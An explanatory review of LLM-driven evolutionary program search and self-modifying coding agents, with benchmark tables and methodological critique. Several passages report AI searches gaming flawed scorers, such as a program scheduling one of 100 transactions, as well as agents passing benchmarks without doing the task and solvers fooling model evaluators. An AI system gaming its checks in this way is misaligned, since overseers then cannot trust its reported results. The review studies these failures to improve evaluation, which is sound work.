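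Several open systems now use similar loops. OpenEvolve reimplements AlphaEvolve. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) is designed to use fewer samples by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones and learning which of several language models to call. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems, and beating both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 with matched budgets.

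### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices. Methods of this kind write the product of matrices A and B as

AB = Σ L_s(A) · R_s(B) · P_s, for s from 1 to r.

L_s(A) and R_s(B) are weighted sums of the entries of A and B, respectively, and each P_s is a fixed matrix. Each term needs one multiplication of two numbers that depend on the input, so the aim is to minimize r, the number of terms. For 4-by-4 matrices, the school method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49.

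AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also extend to larger matrices. The search started from a standard program that adjusts a method's coefficients step by step to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve scored each program by the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. The evolved programs added random noise and a penalty that pushed the coefficients toward integers or half-integers, so that rounding could make the result exact.

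According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the record on 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved it on 14. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 other mathematical problems, starting from simple or random constructions. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Many of the matched records may already be the best possible, so a match does not necessarily mean the search got stuck.

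### Which records still stand

Other systems soon broke many of AlphaEvolve's records. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post and discuss solutions and build on each other's work. By May 2026, agents there had beaten the listed records on 11 of 15 problems taken from AlphaEvolve's work. The table gives some examples, with results from several systems in the last column.

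| Problem | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Best reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for 4-by-4 complex matrices (lower is better) | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380868 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.5053 | 1.5029 |
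| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.9626 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a unit square (higher) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 2.6360 |

One agent broke the sphere record with an arrangement of 594 spheres. It first got the arrangement very close to valid, then noticed that many of the numbers describing it were almost whole and rounded them to make it exact. Agents later extended the idea to reach 604 spheres, which *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* still gave as the latest result in September 2026.

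The record of 48 multiplications still stands. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 as an unsolved problem, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* also gives 48 as the best known and describes a version without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) extends the method to any number system that allows division by 2.

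This record is separate from the one for very large matrices. Used recursively, the 48-multiplication method takes about n^2.79 multiplications for n-by-n matrices, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. But theorists already had methods with exponents near 2.37. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered that exponent slightly, using AlphaEvolve to design a better optimizer. By November the exponent had fallen to 9/4, a bound discussed in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026).

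### A better program or a better solver

The search for a 48-multiplication method produced an artifact, meaning a program or construction that people can keep and use, but it did not change Gemini's weights. The model would have started an unrelated problem with the same ability as before.

An artifact can still be very valuable. One program that AlphaEvolve evolved recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. Another sped up an important operation in training Gemini by 23%, which cut the total training time by 1%. People can also add an artifact to the database for a later search, but it helps only with problems it fits.

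The database can also extend what the whole system can do while the model's weights stay fixed. An experiment in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the effect of training. The paper's method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single problem while searching for a solution to it. The researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for an operation used in protein-structure prediction. Each version of the search had 25,600 attempts.

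| Builds on earlier programs | Trains the weights | Running time of best program |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 microseconds |
| No | Yes | 5,274 microseconds |
| Yes | No | 2,061 microseconds |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 microseconds |

The best human program took 1,371 microseconds. Building on earlier programs cut the running time by more than half with no change to the weights, whereas training alone barely reduced it. We would expect this if the earlier programs served as stepping stones to faster ones. The table shows only one run of each version, though the differences are large.

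Training helped once the model could build on earlier programs, but only with the right objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, while a search for a record needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward R the weight

e^(βR) / average of e^(βR),

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. With β = 2, two attempts with rewards of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.24 and 1.76. The method adjusts β during the search. When the researchers trained for the average reward instead, the best program took 1,986 microseconds, only slightly better than without training.

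### Whether the training carries over

Yuksekgonul and colleagues designed TTT-Discover to solve one problem, and they say that generalizing to others is not the goal. Its best program also ran faster than the top human entries on three types of chip that were not used to time programs during training. This shows that the program transferred to new hardware, but it does not show that the model became better at other problems.

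*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) directly tests transfer. It combines an AlphaEvolve-style database with GRPO training. At each step, the model edits 32 programs from the database 16 times each, and the scores serve as rewards. The table shows averages over three runs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Problem | With training | Without training, same number of steps | Without training, three times as many steps |
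|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.350 | 2.027 | 2.099 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.641 | 1.683 | 1.677 |
| Hadamard matrix problem (higher) | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.492 |

Training improved results on all three problems when the number of steps was equal. On the Hadamard problem, the untrained model had a slightly better average than the trained model when given three times as many steps, but its best run was still worse. The comparison counts generated programs but not the computation used to update the weights.

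Wang and colleagues then took the model from partway through its best circle-packing run, froze its weights and used it to evolve programs for other problems. It did better on average than the original model, and often matched or beat models trained directly on those problems, but its best scores improved only slightly. In a separate control on the third autocorrelation inequality, a model rewarded only for correct formatting averaged 1.678, no better than the original model. This makes it less likely that training only taught the model to write edits in the required format.

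This is a gained ability, because it carried over in the model's weights to problems outside the training. However, the evidence comes from one checkpoint of one small model, chosen from the best of three runs. All the problems involved editing Python programs that optimize a mathematical quantity, so the model may have learned general habits for improving such programs. Its circle packings also scored well below the human record of 2.634. An 8-billion-parameter model did beat AlphaEvolve's original record on circle packing, but it did so both with and without training.

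### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

To test how much evolution contributed, Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse than full AlphaEvolve on matrix multiplication and sphere arrangements over three runs. But it is a weak form of sampling, because a model that has to edit a poor program may do worse than one that can write its own from scratch.

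In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. One sampled programs independently and kept the best. The other generated programs in batches and showed the model earlier ones that had run successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batch method did so on six.

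These results suggest that much of ShinkaEvolve's machinery is unnecessary at this budget. They are weaker evidence against evolution itself, because the batch method also builds on earlier programs. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected the count. On the 11-dimensional sphere problem, ShinkaEvolve found 402 spheres and the simpler methods found 438, all far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so this gap does not show what its search method contributed.

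With 25,600 attempts, whether OpenEvolve beats independent sampling depends on the problem. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, independent sampling by Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 0.380906, beating OpenEvolve's 0.380965 and AlphaEvolve's published result. OpenEvolve beat sampling on the two autocorrelation inequalities and a cell biology problem, even though its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer.

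Evolution can also have an advantage when the number of proposals is small. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to write programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Evolution and repeated prompting each had ten runs of 64 proposals. Repeated prompting gained little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving.

Sampling seems to be enough when a model can write a good optimizer in one attempt and let it do most of the searching. Evolution helps more when a good solution requires a series of improvements and each one raises the score. If the score stays at zero until the whole solution works, evolution has no basis for choosing among partial solutions, just as GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Sampling may be enough for more problems as models improve, because a stronger model can do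 more in a single attempt.

Many evolutionary runs contain only a short series of improvements. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 steps each across four systems. The chain of parents from the best program back to the starting one had a median length of six on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most of the other steps went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. About 30% of the lines models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. These findings may help explain why simple methods can perform about as well as evolutionary search.

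The size of the budget can also change which method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On a data-transfer planning task, one of them, EvoX, came last when they compared single runs but first when they compared the best of 40. Researchers who report only one run of each method could therefore pick the wrong one as best.

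### What people supplied

People choose the problem, the scorer, the starting program and the advice in the prompt, and these choices can matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes the best known score, advice to use larger circles near the center and a suggested software library. All three of Gideoni and colleagues' runs with this prompt reached ShinkaEvolve's published result. When they removed most of the advice, only one run in three did.

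Changing the mathematical formulation had an even larger effect. On the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions more easily. ShinkaEvolve and both simpler methods then reached the same bound of 0.3482, a much larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's.

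AlphaEvolve's results also depended on expert help. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it set records and advised on how to present them. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues improved the results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, though the 48-multiplication result came from a simple starting program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes later work with AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues note that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could decide whether the system improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the goals and constraints to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

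The scorer must be written with particular care because a search will exploit mistakes in it. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible. The scorer checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all 100 were present. In two of 40 runs, a method called AdaEvolve found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. This program scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. With only one run, the researchers would probably have missed the fault.

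A scorer can also be correct but too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests and rescored them on its private tests. For two of the four systems, the public gains did not carry over to the private tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

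## Agents that rewrite their own code under a fixed test

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other problems but doesn't change its own code. Other systems apply evolutionary search to the coding agent itself, changing the harness around the language model while the model's weights stay frozen. If a better coding agent is also better at editing its own code, each improvement could make the next one easier to find.

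### From proof to testing

The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a program that keeps searching for proofs about itself. It rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it will do in the future. The proof has to account for the time spent searching, which the machine could have spent on its task. A rewrite can change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

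Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a modern agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, point out that the effect of giving a coding agent a tool for running tests depends on how the model was trained and what it is working on, and that a tool built for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to cover the behavior of a large neural network on tasks it has not yet seen. Current systems therefore make the change, run the new version on a benchmark and compare scores. This is practical, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a change can raise the score by luck, or help on the benchmark and do harm elsewhere.

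Neither version can solve uncomputable problems. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) shows that if outside resources such as a frozen model and a set of tests are fixed, one unchanging program could simulate the agent's whole history, including its rewrites. Any gain must therefore be in what the agent can do within a realistic budget, which only experiments can measure.

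### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model from Anthropic, and had a command line and a file editor that could only overwrite whole files. Each of the 80 rounds has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record on a failed task and suggests one general improvement.
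3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest agents attempt 200. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

The chance of picking a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but less explored agent. This helped in practice, since the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

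The researchers tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. On Polyglot, o3-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, attempted the tasks while Claude still made the edits to the agent's code. The table shows the best agent from each version of the system, on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

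| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit (frozen improver) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest agent (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

With a frozen improver, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the gain did not depend on agents getting better at editing themselves. The remaining 11 points may come from better editing, but the comparison is not exact. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the frozen-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. The paper reports one SWE-bench run of each version. Chen and colleagues explain that this kind of control tests whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run. It doesn't isolate the improver's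 effect, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on.

The Polyglot evidence is somewhat stronger. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the frozen version's 28.0% is well outside the variation between runs. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the frozen version. This suggests that the full system edits more reliably, but the figure was also 32.5% for the version without an archive, whose improver could change, so the choice of parent must matter too.

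Scores on the tasks used for selection also overstate the gain. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of which the search had not used, the best agent solved 30.7% of tasks and the starting agent 14.2%. That is a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the smaller set used for selection. o1's prompt also contained the hidden tests for the failed task, so answers could have leaked into an agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

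### The same model in a hand-built harness

OpenHands, a hand-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, or about 102 tasks compared with the evolved agent's 100. The search therefore brought the model to roughly the level human engineers had already reached with it. Much of the rise from 20% to 50% came from removing obstacles in the starting harness, and that improvement isn't evidence that the agent can solve tasks that were out of the model's reach. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent clearly beat Aider, a popular hand-built coding agent.

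More attempts may explain another part of the gain. One early change let the agent make up to three attempts, trying again if the last one had changed no code or had changed only test files. Other changes had it write several solutions and ask a model to choose the best. A single attempt by the evolved agent can therefore contain several attempts by the underlying model, so part of its higher score may reflect the model's pass@k. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent. Separating the effect of a better method from that of extra attempts would require giving the starting agent the same budget per task and the same way of choosing among its answers.

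*Doc2Harness* (2026) raises this objection to harness evolution in general, since improvements on later tasks could also come from more search. It also cites a benchmark in which changing the harness moved scores by 27.4 points, while changing the model moved them by 29.4.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the evolved harnesses helped in new settings.

| Harness evolved on | Tested on | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
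|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

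On Polyglot, the harness evolved on SWE-bench came within two points of the one evolved on Polyglot itself, so its changes were useful for programming in general. In a separate test, a harness evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all the languages.

The harness evolved on Polyglot added little more than one point to a Claude model's score on the same benchmark. The paper presents this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the small gain suggests that many of the changes dealt with problems specific to o3-mini.

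### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a good programmer is also good at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks the correlation was only 0.29, weighted by the number of tests behind each score, and on Polyglot it was 0.38.

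Their Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The ideal measure, clade-metaproductivity (CMP), is the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in the clade. Since nobody can know that in advance, the system estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

CMP(a) ≈ S / (S + F),

where S and F are the total numbers of tests that agent a and its descendants have passed and failed.

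Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tests and its descendants passed 8 of 40, while agent B passed 8 of 20 and its descendants passed 24 of 40. A's own score is higher, 60% to 40%. But the system is more likely to build on B, because B's clade (B and its descendants) passed 32 of 60 tests, or 53%, while A's passed 20 of 60, or 33%.

To choose which agent to expand, the system draws a random number for each one from a Beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + S) and τ(1 + F), then picks the agent with the highest draw rather than the highest estimate. Draws vary widely for clades with few tests, so these clades still have a chance. The factor τ grows as the budget runs out, which makes the choices less random. After every test, the system decides whether to create another agent or test an existing one further, so it can quickly drop an agent that keeps failing.

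Wang and colleagues prove that a search with the exact CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The actual system only roughly estimates CMP, so the theorem does not guarantee that its choices are good. The estimate did predict descendants' success better than an agent's own score did, with weighted correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation falls to 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule.

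The researchers then compared three systems that started from the same agent and had 800 test attempts each. The third, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), always edits the agent with the best score. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, one size of the open model Qwen3-Coder made the edits and another attempted the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
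|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin version by two tasks out of 60, but the paper gives a single score for each system, without a spread across runs. SICA also ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its SWE-bench budget. The saving in time is clearer. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 1,231 and 2,385 for the Darwin version, partly because it runs edits and tests in parallel. All the experiments cost about $5,000 in total. Since all three systems modify themselves, these results compare ways of choosing parents and don't measure how much self-modification adds.

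In a longer run, with 8,000 test attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. This was higher than any hand-built agent using that model on the public leaderboard, but the search had selected agents by their scores on these same tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the final agent on 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had never used. It solved about 83 (40.1%), compared with 72 (34.8%) for the starting agent and 82 (39.6%) for SWE-agent, a hand-built system using the same model. The improvements to the harness carried over to new tasks and brought it level with a good human design.

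### Making the editing procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot change the step in which o1 reads a failure and writes instructions for the next edit. The prompts for this step are specific to programming, and there is no reason to expect an agent that improves at another task, such as reviewing papers, to become better at editing code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, in a single program. The meta agent can also edit itself, and its initial instruction is to modify any part of the code. The model's weights, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents remain fixed.

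HyperAgents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, with the same model settings and 80 rounds. HyperAgents' median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the search tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark.

The researchers also ran it for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the robot task. The table gives median test scores over five runs of each search.

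| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

HyperAgents significantly outperformed the versions with a frozen improver or no archive. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant.

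The zeros in the paper-review column are a misleading measure of starting ability. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Flipping a coin would get about half the decisions right, so much of the rise to 0.710 could come from fixing the format. The median run with a frozen improver did not fix even the format on the final test. The control therefore shows that the evolved meta agents were better than a very weak one, which had almost no guidance about what to change.

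### Moving an improver to a new task

In the paper's most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design, stopped them from changing further, and gave each 50 rounds to improve an agent at a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. In separate runs, they transferred the meta agent, the task agent, both or neither.

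| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

The runs in which the researchers transferred only the meta agent had the same starting task agent and number of rounds as the runs in which they transferred neither agent, so comparing them is close to a swap test. The evolved meta agents were much better at improving task agents. They had acquired code to track scores across versions and a memory file to record what had worked. One entry in the file says that a revised paper reviewer had started to accept 94% of papers, and includes a plan for stricter rejection criteria.

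However, the initial grader also scored zero because of its output format. The evolved meta agents may have done better partly because they had learned to check for this kind of fault. Starting both kinds of meta agent from a grader that already answered in the right format would show how much of the advantage remains.

The head start seems mainly to save time, since a longer experiment gave no clear evidence that it raises the score that agents can eventually reach. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred agents reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

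Zhang and colleagues also started one search from ProofAutoGrader, a hand-built grader, using a transferred meta agent. Accuracy rose from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search. This gain is much smaller, and it can't come from repairing a broken output format. The researchers say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

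### Evolved harnesses on a current model

Most of these experiments used models that are now far behind the best. Iacob and colleagues ran a more recent comparison using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software tasks. Their main system also evolves its evaluators, but their baseline keeps the test fixed and combines HyperAgents' editable meta agent with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents. During the search, the meta agent ran at high reasoning effort, while the agents attempting the tasks ran at low effort, so they did relatively little thinking before acting. The table compares the resulting harness with mini-SWE-agent, a simple hand-built harness, on tasks the search had not used.

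| Reasoning effort | Hand-built harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% |

The evolved harness helped most at low effort, the level at which the search had tested it, and gave no advantage at high effort. The hand-built harness at medium effort also scored higher than the evolved one at low effort. We would expect these results if the evolved harness mostly made up for thinking that the model could do itself with more computation. But this was one search on one benchmark, and a search that tested agents at high effort might have found different changes.

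A harness can also raise its score by exploiting features of the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes measuring this by finding the shortcuts in an evolved harness, disabling them and checking how far the score falls. The drop counts as overfitting, and the rest of the gain is more likely to reflect useful changes.

That method still relies on the benchmark score, which may be a poor guide to the real goal. Chen and colleagues cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed the tests for accepting them, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and HyperAgents cannot change the tests that decide which versions survive, so the search won't select for anything important that those tests fail to measure.

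## Evaluators that evolve with the agents they judge

A fixed test can limit a search, because once most candidates pass nearly everything, their scores no longer show which is better. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Who evaluates the evaluator*, report that their searches stalled in this way, and argue that the test sets an upper limit on how good an agent can become. That claim is slightly too strong, because an agent may pick up skills that the test doesn't measure.

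Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, an audit by the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark found agents doing this on older coding benchmarks. Some work has no automatic test. No program can determine whether a scientific paper is good or whether a proof written in ordinary English is complete, so the evaluator has to be a person or another language model. A solver can learn to fool a model.

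In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable. The results in *Cooper* (2025) support this only for learned rewards. When a model trained against a fixed reward model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, while its reward rose to nearly 1. When the reward model trained alongside it, accuracy reached 58.05%. But training with a fixed set of rules for checking answers also produced steady improvement. The collapse therefore seems to come from uncorrected mistakes in the learned reward model, which an exact checker doesn't make.

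### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets evaluators improve during a search, but replaces them only at set times. Its name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. Like HyperAgents, it keeps an archive of programs that a meta agent can edit. Each program contains evaluators as well as the agents that do the work. For scientific papers, there is a writer and a reviewer, and the search has five steps:

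1. The system freezes one reviewer for a period called an epoch. This reviewer accepts or rejects the papers from every writer in the archive.
2. The meta agent edits existing programs to produce new writers and reviewers. The system tests the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. Here it consists of 100 papers, of which human reviewers accepted half.
3. At the end of the epoch, the new reviewer with the best anchor score replaces the frozen one if it scores higher.
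4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. Scores that came from human labels or software tests remain.
5. Machine-written papers that the old reviewer accepted go into a pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them.

The system compares cautious estimates of reviewers' accuracy to avoid promoting one that was just lucky. If a reviewer has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, its estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. A new reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers gets about 64%, so it doesn't replace a current reviewer that is right on 80 of 100 and gets about 73%.

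Erasing the old scores allows a new reviewer to influence the search. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after the reviewer was replaced. But agents whose scores are erased must be scored again, so the system considers replacing the reviewer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. With a budget of B evaluations, it then re-scores at most 2B records. Replacing the reviewer after every evaluation could require re-scoring a number of records proportional to B².

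With a pool, a reviewer's score is

p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on papers that humans accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5. One that is right about 80% of both kinds of human paper and rejects 70% of the pool scores 0.775. However, nobody checks whether the papers in the pool are bad. The system assumes that the old reviewer was wrong to accept them, although some may have deserved it.

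### What the replacement guarantee covers

Write Q(e) for evaluator e's accuracy on the anchor. If the system tests every candidate on the whole anchor and keeps the current evaluator in a tie, each replacement must raise Q. With N equally weighted examples, Q rises by at least 1/N each time, so there can be at most N replacements. If the system instead estimates Q from some of the examples, and every estimate is within η of the true value, then

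Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

For example, if each estimate can be off by 3 percentage points, a new evaluator could look better and still be up to 6 points worse.

The guarantee assumes that the anchor and its labels never change, that evaluators behave exactly as they did when tested, and that the current evaluator is always among the candidates. The second assumption would fail if a company silently updated the model underlying an evaluator. Adding a pool also weakens the guarantee, because the score then measures something slightly different in each epoch. Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. It does not show that an evaluator will judge new kinds of work correctly, or that the agents it guides will improve.

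### Coding results

DeepSWE has 113 software tasks written from scratch, each with a hand-written program to check the solution, according to Epoch AI. Iacob and colleagues used 28 tasks to guide edits, 57 to select agents and 28 for the final test. They compared the fixed-evaluator search described earlier with one that added a co-evolving code reviewer as an extra signal. Both searches ran the coding agents on GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort and scored them with DeepSWE's own tests. The table shows results on the 28 final tasks.

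| Reasoning effort | Unmodified model, simple harness | Fixed-evaluator search | Co-evolving search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the co-evolved agent solved 23 tasks and the fixed-evaluator agent solved 21. Each agent came from a single search, so a two-task difference could easily be chance. The fixed-evaluator search continued long after it found its best agent, to several times the cost at that point, without finding a better one. Lack of time doesn't explain its lower score, but another search of the same kind might have stalled at a different level.

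The most important comparison for judging whether co-evolution added new capabilities is with the unmodified model at high effort, which solves 83.0% of the tasks, slightly more than the co-evolved agent solves at low effort. Most of the agent's 13-point gain at low effort therefore appears to be performance that the model could already deliver by thinking for longer. When both run at high effort, the co-evolved agent leads by 2.7 points, which is less than one task. Extra thinking alone might not close this gap, because the unmodified model scores only 80.4% at the two settings above high. But the gap is too small to show that the agent can solve anything new. A better test would be whether the agent solves tasks that the unmodified model fails in all four of its officially recorded attempts.

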